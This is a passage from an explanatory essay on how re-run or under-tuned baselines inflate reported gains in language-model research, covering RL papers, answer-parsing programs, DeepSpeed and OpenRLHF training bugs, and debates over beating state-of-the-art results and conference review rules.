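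Belz and colleagues couldn't explain why lower scores were so much more common than higher ones. Two causes seem likely. If the original researchers published the best of several runs, a repeat will usually score closer to the average, and the lower score is fairer. But mistakes in the re-run also tend to lower scores, since a wrong learning rate or a missing preprocessing step rarely helps, and then the published score is fairer. The two scores alone don't show which cause applies.

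These studies were also mainly meant to reproduce a result, so baselines in papers that promote a new method may come out even lower.

### Starting models in reinforcement learning papers

Researchers who train a language model further by reinforcement learning usually measure the gain over the starting model, which they re-run themselves as a baseline. In the essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting model's score in seven widely shared papers of this kind with the score from the model's developers or from standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the seven papers reported much lower scores, and in several cases even the trained model scored below the better figure for the starting model.

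Chandak and colleagues didn't run the models again, so they could only suggest causes:

- **Prompts.** A model that has only learned to continue text is sensitive to how a question is worded, and it often does better after seeing a few worked examples.
- **Answer parsing.** A program searches each response for the final answer. If it looks in only one place, it marks correct answers elsewhere as wrong.
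- **Decoding settings.** An unsuitable temperature can lower the score, and a tight limit on response length can cut a solution off before the answer.

All three can lower the starting model's score more than the trained model's. During training, the model gets a reward only when the checking program accepts its answer, so it learns to write answers in a form the program accepts.

The discrepancy is especially large in one of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They report that before this training the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, *Absolute Zero* (2025) lists 64.2%, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 63.6%.

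The essay reports a gain of 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers, which puts the trained model at 49.4 + 28.8 = 78.2%. Against a baseline of 64.3%, the gain is 13.9 points, less than half as large, and the error reduction falls from 57% to 39%.

The paper's main claim was that useless rewards work almost as well as correct ones. Its June 2025 version gives slightly different gains from those in the essay, including 29.1 points for correct rewards. The last column below shows the gains recalculated from the higher starting score.

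| What the model was rewarded for | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain from 64.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Putting any answer in the expected format | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

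Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the reported baseline, but only 46% against the higher baseline. The format reward produces no gain over the higher baseline.

### Would a better setup also raise the trained model?

The last column combines a trained score from one setup with a starting score from another. A reader raised this problem in a comment under the essay, arguing that the evidence was equally consistent with a better setup adding about 15 points to every model, trained or not. The trained model would then score about 93%, and the gain of 28.8 points would be correct. To rule this out, someone would have to run the same evaluation on both the starting model and the trained one.

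The reader also found 49% believable, because the model's developers report only 55.4% with four worked examples. Chandak and colleagues replied that the developers' figure is for the full MATH test set, not the 500-problem subset. They agreed that re-evaluating every model in one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the seven papers' trained models weren't public. They maintained that if changing the settings can raise accuracy this much, a gain after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model reasons better. The reader concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than calling them false.

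Two sets of results make it unlikely that the original evaluation scored every model about 15 points too low. In the first, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models that other groups had trained from it, all in the same setup. The trained models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4% on MATH-500, which is 12.2 to 15.1 points above the starting model. These aren't the models from *Spurious Rewards*, but the gains are close to the recalculated 14.2 points and about half the reported 29.1. The developers' instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, far below the 93% that the *Spurious Rewards* model would reach if its score were 15 points too low.

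The second set is in an appendix to *Spurious Rewards* itself. Shao and colleagues gave the untrained model five different prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's default, used for the main results | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1% |
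| A paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

They then trained the model with each prompt. With the first three, its final scores were similar, although its starting scores had been almost 14 points apart. A better prompt therefore raised the starting score much more than the final one, as Chandak and colleagues had suspected.

Parsing explains less of the difference than prompts do. The filler text gave the highest accuracy even though it produced fewer readable answers than the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Shao and colleagues point to this model's habit of working through problems by writing Python code without running it. It did so in 65% of its responses, which were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of responses with code to about 90%, even with useless rewards. A prompt that encouraged code raised accuracy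 by 15.0 points without training, which would bring the model to about 64%.

The February 2026 revision of the paper still reports the 29.1-point gain, but its abstract now warns that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards without any real improvement in ability. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three explanations: the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already had, the model had seen the test problems before, or it was strong enough to improve without a useful signal. To support the second, it cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 3.8%. Whichever explanation is right, the gain to be explained is probably closer to 6.5 points than to 21.4.

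### The same answers scored by different programs

Outside mathematics, how a scoring program parses responses can matter a great deal. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took models whose trained versions are public, generated responses from each starting model and its trained version, and scored the same responses with several programs.

The models had learned to put the final answer in a "box", a formatting command from mathematical typesetting. One question asks for a runner's average speed. The starting model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model ends with a boxed B. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes gives credit to the trained model alone. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the measured gain depended on the program:

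| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain from training |
| --- | --- |
| Only in the box | 30.6 points |
| In the box or in a clearly stated answer (Lyu's program) | 9.8 points |
| In the box first, then for any answer letter in the text | 1.0 points |
| On a line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Lyu's program also missed some of the starting model's answers here, so even 9.8 is too high.

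Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with programs copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's program. By this comparison, 82% of the gain came from the format of the answers. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses instead.

On MATH-500, where the starting and trained models both put nearly all their answers in boxes, the format accounted for almost none of the gain. It also accounted for only about 2% of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some scoring programs to benchmarks that the programs' developers don't use them on, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published gain. However, a survey of 18 recent model releases found that 13 of 17 comparable results came from extracting answers from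 generated text, where the same error can occur.

### Two software errors in supervised fine-tuning

A trained baseline can also be too low because of a fault in the training software. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In 2025 several groups proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two stages into one, and reported better results than SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two errors in widely used software that had weakened the SFT baselines in these comparisons.

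The more serious error is in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of training examples often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches. For each one it calculates gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. It should add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and then update the weights once. To save memory, users can keep the optimizer in the computer's main memory. With this option, the software did the following:

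1. It calculated the gradients for the first micro-batch on the graphics processor and copied them to main memory.
2. It calculated the gradients for the other micro-batches and added them to the total on the graphics processor.
3. It never copied the new total to main memory.
4. The optimizer updated the weights using only the gradients from the first micro-batch.

If a batch of 64 solutions is split into eight micro-batches, 56 of the solutions have no effect on the update. The program doesn't crash, and the model still learns, but less well. DeepSpeed's developers introduced the error in September 2024. Limozin and colleagues fixed it by moving the copying step to run after every micro-batch, and the developers have accepted the fix.

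The second error is in how some programs average the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They should average it over all the tokens in the solutions, but OpenRLHF, a training program that can use DeepSpeed, averaged it within each group of examples and then averaged those averages. Suppose one group has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.5. The correct average is 650 / 1,100 = 0.59, but the average of the two averages is 1.0, because each token in the short group counts ten times as much as one in the long group.

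This shortcut came from pretraining software, where every group has the same number of tokens and both calculations give the same result. In SFT, worked solutions vary in length, so the error affects almost every step.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each error fixed separately and with both fixed. They also trained it with verl, a different program that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, with standard deviations across three training runs.

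| SFT software | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient copying fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Fixing the gradients alone accounts for 5.1 points of the 5.7-point difference. The averaging error changes the score by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which three runs per version can't reliably separate from chance. The corrected OpenRLHF matches verl, which is good evidence that no other large error remains.

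### How one faulty setup reached several papers

LUFFY, one of the first of these mixed-policy methods, used an SFT baseline trained in OpenRLHF with the faulty DeepSpeed option. Later papers used the same training data and followed its setup, or copied its baseline scores.

| Method | How it combines SFT and reinforcement learning | Its SFT baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LUFFY | adds expert solutions to the model's own attempts | trained with both errors |
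| ReLIFT | alternates between the two, with SFT on the hardest problems | trained in Llama-Factory, which can have both errors; exact settings unpublished |
| Prefix-RFT | has the model continue from the start of expert solutions | copied from LUFFY |
| HPT | uses SFT on problems where every attempt fails | not described, except that it followed earlier work closely |
| SRFT | uses both in every batch | trained with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's |

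SRFT's SFT baseline was too low for a different reason. It was under-tuned, as BERT was. Limozin and colleagues reproduced the baseline with SRFT's settings and got 48.3. With LUFFY's settings and working software, SFT scored 53.8. SRFT scored 55.9 on the same benchmarks, so its lead over SFT shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The gradient error affected the SFT baselines but not the mixed-policy methods, because those methods were trained in verl. Several papers reported similar SFT scores, but the similarity came from shared software, copied scores or weak settings, so it was not independent confirmation.

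### The corrected baseline against its rivals

With working software, SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best mathematics score. The table compares the corrected systems with the mixed-policy methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first column averages six mathematics benchmarks. The second shows how well the training carries over to other subjects by averaging ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

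| System | Mathematics | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| Same, with a tenth of the reinforcement learning steps | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SRFT (published) | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT (published) | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT (published) | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY (published) | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY (re-run) | 46.3 | 58.0 |
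| ReLIFT (re-run) | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The two-stage method leads the best rival, SRFT, by 3.8 points on mathematics. On Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, its lead is much larger, with 43.7 against 21.5 for HPT. Corrected SFT alone reaches 33.9. Limozin and colleagues attribute the larger lead to Llama's weak mathematics at the start. When nearly every attempt fails, reinforcement learning gets almost no useful signal. After SFT, the model was already earning about 60% of the possible reward when reinforcement learning began.

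On the other subjects, SRFT is still ahead by 2.6 points. Most of that gap comes from GPQA, where it scored 46.4 against 40.6. The paper's title is therefore too broad for these results, though the two-stage method still beats the other four baselines there.

Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and copied the scores of the other three methods from their papers. Their LUFFY re-run scored 3.8 points below the published mathematics result, so the re-run may have been too low. They report both scores. The 3.8-point lead is measured from SRFT's published score, so a weak re-run didn't create it. On Llama, though, the three copied results, including HPT's 21.5, come from papers that used a different prompt format.

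The methods also use different amounts of computation. Limozin and colleagues estimate that the short version of their pipeline needs about 55% of LUFFY's arithmetic operations. By the same method, the full version needs roughly 14 × 10¹⁹ operations, about twice as many as LUFFY. The short version is the fairer comparison, and it leads SRFT on mathematics by 2.4 points.

The experiments, on two models trained on mathematics, show that the published comparisons were unsound, but not that mixing the two kinds of training is useless. Nobody has yet tested whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model first trained with properly working SFT.

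### Checks on a re-run baseline

The simplest check is to compare the re-run with the published score and report both. On MATH-500, the three other scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were within 0.7 points of one another, so a result 14 points lower should have prompted a search for the cause. On tests with only 30 questions, scores vary by several points between seeds, so only a larger gap is informative.

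Re-run baselines need checking even in careful evaluations. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B at 3.3% on MATH-500 and its trained version at 12.0%. Zeng and colleagues, who did the training, report 29.6% and 59.0%. They used a simpler prompt for this model because it follows instructions poorly, which may explain the difference. Here the low re-run scores made the gain look smaller, at 8.7 points instead of 29.4.

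Comparing a re-run baseline with a published score doesn't help if the published score is also too low. A researcher who got 48.3 from the faulty SFT software could have compared it with the 49.7 in the SRFT paper and seen nothing wrong, although 54 was possible.

Running the baseline in a second framework can catch this kind of error, but only if the two frameworks don't share the faulty code. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory can both use DeepSpeed, so they could produce the same wrong result. The comparison with verl exposed the problem, and so did the gradients, which were far smaller than normal in the faulty runs. A short training run might have been enough to notice that.

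Evaluation software also needs to be compared, because it can change a model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models on AIME'24 with two evaluation programs, keeping the hardware, settings and seeds the same. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, but the second scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

Researchers can also release the model's response to every question, as Chandak and colleagues ask. Anyone can then rescore the responses with a different program, as Lyu did on a laptop, or run a paired significance test. Before training, researchers can check what share of the starting model's responses contain an answer that their scoring program can read. If the share is low, the program will probably exaggerate the gain from training.

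Testing the model with another prompt or temperature requires its trained weights, so these should be public along with the saved responses. The baseline's prompt should also be chosen on development data, because the 68.8% with the Latin filler text was the best of five test scores and might be partly luck.

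## Whether a paper must beat the best earlier result

Most papers that propose a method argue that it is better because the new system scores higher than the others, the difference is too large to be luck, the table includes the best earlier system, and every system had the same resources and was tested in the same way. Readers can check parts of this argument from the paper alone.

| Premise | What a reader can check in the paper | What a reader can't see there |
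| --- | --- | --- |
| The new system scores higher | whether the subtraction is right, whether both scores come from the same test set, whether one is an ensemble | whether the scoring program treats both systems' answers fairly |
| The difference isn't luck | the size of the test set, the number of seeds, the spread between runs | how often the two systems disagree, unless the authors release their answers; runs the authors left out |
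| The table includes the best earlier system | the names and dates of the competitors | competitors the authors missed |
| Every system had the same resources and protocol | which scores the authors copied; model sizes, training data and tuning trials, if the authors give them | tuning the authors don't mention; software errors |

Subtracting the earlier score from the new one is the easiest check, and it would have caught the incorrect 5.6-point gain in the first version of the BERT abstract. A reader can also estimate the smallest gain that a test set can reliably detect. If two systems disagree on 5% of 2,000 test items, that gain is about 1.4 points with a paired test. A 0.6-point gain on such a test set, from one run per system, is weak evidence of an improvement.

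A reader can't confirm from the paper alone that its results table includes the best earlier system, but the dates of the competing systems give a hint. If the newest is two years older than the paper, the reader should search for later results.

Comparing systems with equal resources includes giving them the same information. In a 2014 post on the blog nlpers, NLP researcher Hal Daumé recalls that Regina Barzilay of MIT responded to a talk about a new summarization system by asking whether any of the baselines had access to the same information. None did, so the gain could have come from the extra data rather than the technique. Daumé fixed this before publishing.

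Even if all four premises hold, the experiment shows only that one program beat another. Lin points out that researchers compare implementations, not mathematical models. For example, researchers use the name BM25 for several variants of a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. One study tested four search programs described as using BM25 and found substantial differences in quality. A reported gain over BM25 may therefore be over one group's version of it.

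### Adding the method to a stronger system

A new technique can raise a weak system's score by fixing a problem that better systems don't have. Researchers can check for this by adding the technique to a strong system and seeing whether the score still rises. Lin gives little weight to wins over weak baselines for this reason.

Yang and colleagues did this with five neural ranking models and RM3, the older search method. They combined the two scores for each document:

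final score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × RM3 score

They chose the weight α on validation queries. If a neural model did not improve the ranking, the best α would be close to 0 and the ranking would be almost the same as RM3's. Each model could therefore improve on RM3's ranking with little risk of making it worse.

RM3 alone scored higher than 86 of the 109 papers in the survey. Of the five models tested on top of RM3, only DRMM improved it significantly, and the combination beat 98 papers. The improvement (p = 0.0032) remains significant after correcting for testing five models. The original DRMM paper showed that DRMM helps, but not that RM3, a simpler system, already scored higher with default settings than the paper's final result.

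Some researchers object that a neural model can always be added to a strong baseline later. Lin replies that they must show this, because gains from different techniques often aren't additive. In a 2016 study, some techniques that improved a weak search system made a strong one worse. But Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 study of search result diversification (covering different meanings of a query) in which gains were additive after better tuning.

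### Gains that depend on the baseline

Daumé disputes another assumption behind the demand for strong baselines, namely that a method which improves a strong system will improve a weaker one by at least as much. In the machine translation paper Daumé cites, researchers at the company BBN added a neural network to a very strong system and gained 6 BLEU points. (Daumé wrote 8, and a reader corrected it.) Many other groups then built the same network, but Daumé had heard of gains of only 1 to 2 points.

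Daumé believes BBN's result. Two systems can have similar scores and different weaknesses, so the network may have fixed a problem that was large in BBN's system and small in the others. The evidence is thin, because Daumé was reporting what people had said and acknowledged there might be more to the story. A commenter was sceptical because, even if BBN's baseline had been 4 points behind the best systems, a gain of 8 would have put BBN 4 points ahead of everyone. With the corrected gain of 6, the lead would be only 2 points, which is easier to believe.

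Another commenter described a technique that works only in a strong system. A very large language model helps a translation system only if the system's decoder, which searches for the best translation, can consider a great many candidates, and a system with such a decoder is already strong. The commenter still defended reviewers who ask for strong baselines, because weak ones are easier to improve. Few researchers could build a baseline as good as BBN's, and doing so takes the same skills as getting new models working.

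Lin's argument and Daumé's are compatible. The size of a gain depends on both the method and the baseline, since a technique that improves a weak system may not improve a strong one, and may also help a strong system more than a weak one. Researchers who claim to have the best system need to compare it with the best competitor. Those who claim that a technique is generally useful should add it to several systems, as Peters and colleagues did when they put ELMo into models for six tasks.

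Daumé also thinks a record score is a poor main result, because someone else will usually beat it within a year, leaving readers nothing to learn from the paper. An experiment that isolates one idea stays useful, especially if an error analysis confirms that the idea works for the reason the authors give.

### Criticism of the race for records

Other critics object to requiring a paper to beat the best earlier result at all. They use "SOTA-chasing" for papers that offer a new top score and little else.

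Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, blame this partly on how conferences select papers. Unpaid reviewers have to rank papers with very different strengths, so they fall back on shortcuts, and one of the easiest is to check whether a paper beats the best earlier score. Rogers and Augenstein accept that a paper proposing a system should improve on earlier ones in some way, but the improvement could be that the system needs less computation or data, or is easier to understand. They also say the focus on scores encourages an arms race for training data and computing power. Because new records appear so often, authors' comparisons may be out of date by the time they submit.

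*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) argues that leaderboards reward accuracy over compactness, fairness and energy efficiency. Someone running a model on a phone may prefer one that is a point less accurate but a tenth of the size, and a ranking by accuracy would place that model lower.

Reiter (2022) is harsher in *I dont like leaderboards*. Reiter has seen many papers with small leaderboard gains and found most not worth reading, because they were scientifically doubtful or had little to do with real uses of language technology. This is an experienced reader's impression, not a count.

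Researchers can share a test without competing for the top score. TREC, the US series of shared tests behind the Robust04 collection, asks participants not to advertise their results. The organisers of its Deep Learning track compared types of system, which gave a finding that is still useful after someone has beaten the winning system. Systems built on pretrained language models such as BERT did best, followed by other neural networks and then by traditional methods.

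The main reply to the critics is that competition on benchmarks has worked. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the case against benchmarks clear but treats their success in driving progress as undeniable. Its example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark central to the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. This supports having benchmarks, but it doesn't show that every paper must set a record.

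Lin also defends leaderboards and expects better ones to reduce the chase for wins. If a leaderboard makes the strong baselines obvious, real wins become rarer, and authors have to show the value of their work in other ways. Lin would not object to a neural search paper that admitted a lower score but offered insight. In the 1990s, researchers began ranking documents with language models when it was unclear whether these beat older methods, and the idea still changed how they thought about search.

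Individual researchers have little reason to be the first to use stronger baselines, however, because they would find fewer gains and publish less than their colleagues. Lin therefore wants conference organisers to act, for example by announcing that simple word-matching methods don't count as competitive baselines, adding a question about baselines to the review form and having senior reviewers check the answers.

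### Groups with little computing power

A rule that every paper must beat the best system would favour organisations that can afford the largest models. The Max Planck Institute page mentions the same concern, that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage. The cost depends on what a comparison requires:

- **Testing a released model** is often affordable, since the researchers only have to run it on the benchmark.
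- **Retraining a baseline** can be out of reach. Few groups could have trained RoBERTa, for example.
- **Testing a closed model** costs money for each request, and becomes impossible when the company shuts the model down.

A small group can still train both its method and the baseline at a size that fits its compute budget. The result may not hold for larger models, which gained less from new optimizers in Wen and colleagues' comparisons.

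Search companies may get large gains by training on private records of what their users click, but academics can't repeat those experiments, so Lin calls methods that depend on such data unscientific and leaves them out of the comparison. By the same reasoning, a small group has a good case for leaving out a system that nobody outside its company can examine, as long as the group doesn't claim to have the best system overall.

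### What the conferences ask of reviewers and authors

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs most of the main NLP conferences. Its *Reviewing Advice* (2021) told reviewers not to accept or reject a paper solely on whether its results beat the state of the art. It acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had put too much weight on top scores. ACL (2023) listed reproductions of earlier results and analyses of models among the contributions it welcomes.

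The main conferences now share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, whose guidelines cover most of the premises behind a claimed gain:

| Subject | Instruction to reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| Record scores | They are "neither necessary nor sufficient". If the authors don't claim a record, not having one isn't a problem. |
| Missing competitors | Name the methods that are missing. An omission counts as a weakness only if the work was published at least three months before the deadline. |
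| Closed models | Ask for a comparison only if it bears directly on the authors' claim. |
| Extra experiments | Treat them as suggestions unless the claim depends on them. |
| Tuning | Look for baselines with too little tuning, including of their prompts, and for best results picked from an unknown number of trials. |
| Significance | The main results should ideally have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and the authors should explain how they calculated them. |
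| Repeatability | Check that the authors give enough detail to repeat the experiment, including how they chose hyperparameters. |

Reviewers give separate scores for soundness and excitement, so they can rate a well-supported paper as sound even if they find its result dull.

The guidelines don't set a minimum number of seeds, but they let reviewers question a method that authors justify only by citing an earlier paper. This is useful when a poor setup spreads, as the faulty fine-tuning baselines did.

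The three-month limit protects authors from being faulted for missing work they couldn't have known about, but it also allows some outdated baselines. It would have excused the first BERT paper for missing the named entity result of Akbik and colleagues, which had appeared seven weeks earlier. For resubmitted papers, the three months count back from the original deadline. If researchers submit a paper in January, have it rejected and resubmit it in August, they have to compare it only with work published by the previous October, so the newest result they must include could be ten months old.

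Authors also fill in checklists. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, collected 22 recurring concerns from four decades of research on evaluation. They checked which of them appear in ACL's checklist and in that of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ACL's has items on 8 of the 22 and NeurIPS's on 6. These are the ones that matter most for benchmark gains:

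| Concern | ACL | NeurIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable statistical tests | yes | yes |
| Sample size, power and significance thresholds | no | no |
| Tuning on test data | yes | no |
| Settings of the metric | yes | no |
| Design of the comparison, such as differences in training data | no | no |
| Leaderboard practices | no | no |

Both checklists therefore have questions for authors about statistics, but neither has one about whether the test set was large enough to detect the claimed gain. Neither has a specific item on whether the comparison was fair, so that is left to reviewers. Dhar and colleagues count an item only if it explicitly calls for an action or a disclosure, so a looser reading would find more items. They found no papers on statistical tests among the 80 from 2022 to 2024 in their collection, but they don't claim the collection is complete.

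### Whether authors follow the rules

The available evidence is mostly about code. In *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) examined papers from five conferences between 2016 and 2022. The share of papers with public code rose, and it was highest at the three conferences that promote reproducibility in their submission process. Those submission processes may have helped, but the three conferences may also attract authors who would have released their code anyway.

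Released code often didn't work. Of more than 1,300 papers at EMNLP 2021, 723 linked to code. Arvan and colleagues picked eight of these at random and tried to run their code within fixed limits on time and computing power. Only two produced any results at all. Six of the eight had instructions, a list of required software and scripts, so most of the failures would have passed a checklist for these items. One program crashed after about an hour, and another needed a set of word vectors that was no longer online. A third required several GPUs, which many small groups don't have. Eight papers are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

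ACL Rolling Review reports that some authors answer "yes" to every question on the checklist, including those that don't apply to their work. Since December 2024, it has been able to reject papers without review for serious violations.

Reviewers are also short of time because their numbers haven't kept up with submissions, and they aren't required to run code. ACL Rolling Review (2026) describes the situation as a crisis. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Checking whether a baseline was well tuned takes much longer than checking whether the new score is the highest in the table, so an overloaded reviewer is likely to check only the score.

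### A paper that doesn't claim a record

In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) trained a small language model with 135 million parameters on a single GPU. The model processed about 13 billion tokens of text. Two public models of the same size, SmolLM and SmolLM2, processed 600 billion and 2 trillion tokens on 64 GPUs.

Li downloaded the competing models rather than copying their scores, and ran them all with the same evaluation program, settings and answer parser on six tasks. The table shows the average score and the scores on two of the tasks. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

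| Model | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | Average of six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | 58.5 | 42.9 | 49.2 |
| SmolLM-135M | 56.1 | 37.6 | 47.7 |
| L20-Edu-135M | 49.6 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| OPT-125M | 39.9 | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 39.7 | 30.8 | 39.5 |

In the abstract, Li states that the model trails both SmolLM models and that the paper makes no state-of-the-art claim. Li trained and tested each version once, so doesn't claim significance for small differences. The released version scored highest of six candidates on the same six tasks, 0.09 points above the model before instruction training. Li warns that this choice biases the score upwards and calls the gain only descriptive. Li also reports that reinforcement learning reduced correct answers on 1,319 mathematics problems from 24 to 21, and to 16 in a longer run.

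Li notes that the model reaches 87.1% of SmolLM's average score with 2.17% as many training tokens, but adds that this isn't a measure of efficiency. Five of the six tasks are multiple choice, so random guessing would average about 29, and the model's lead over guessing is about two thirds of SmolLM's. Its half-point average lead over OPT-125M depends on the choice of tasks, since it is almost 10 points ahead on ARC-Easy and more than 12 behind on LAMBADA.

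These comparisons show how good the model is, but not whether Li's training recipe is better than SmolLM's. To test that, Li would have to train a model with SmolLM's recipe on the same 13 billion tokens. This would take about four days on the same GPU at the average speed of Li's first training stage, so even a researcher with one GPU could run a fair baseline here.
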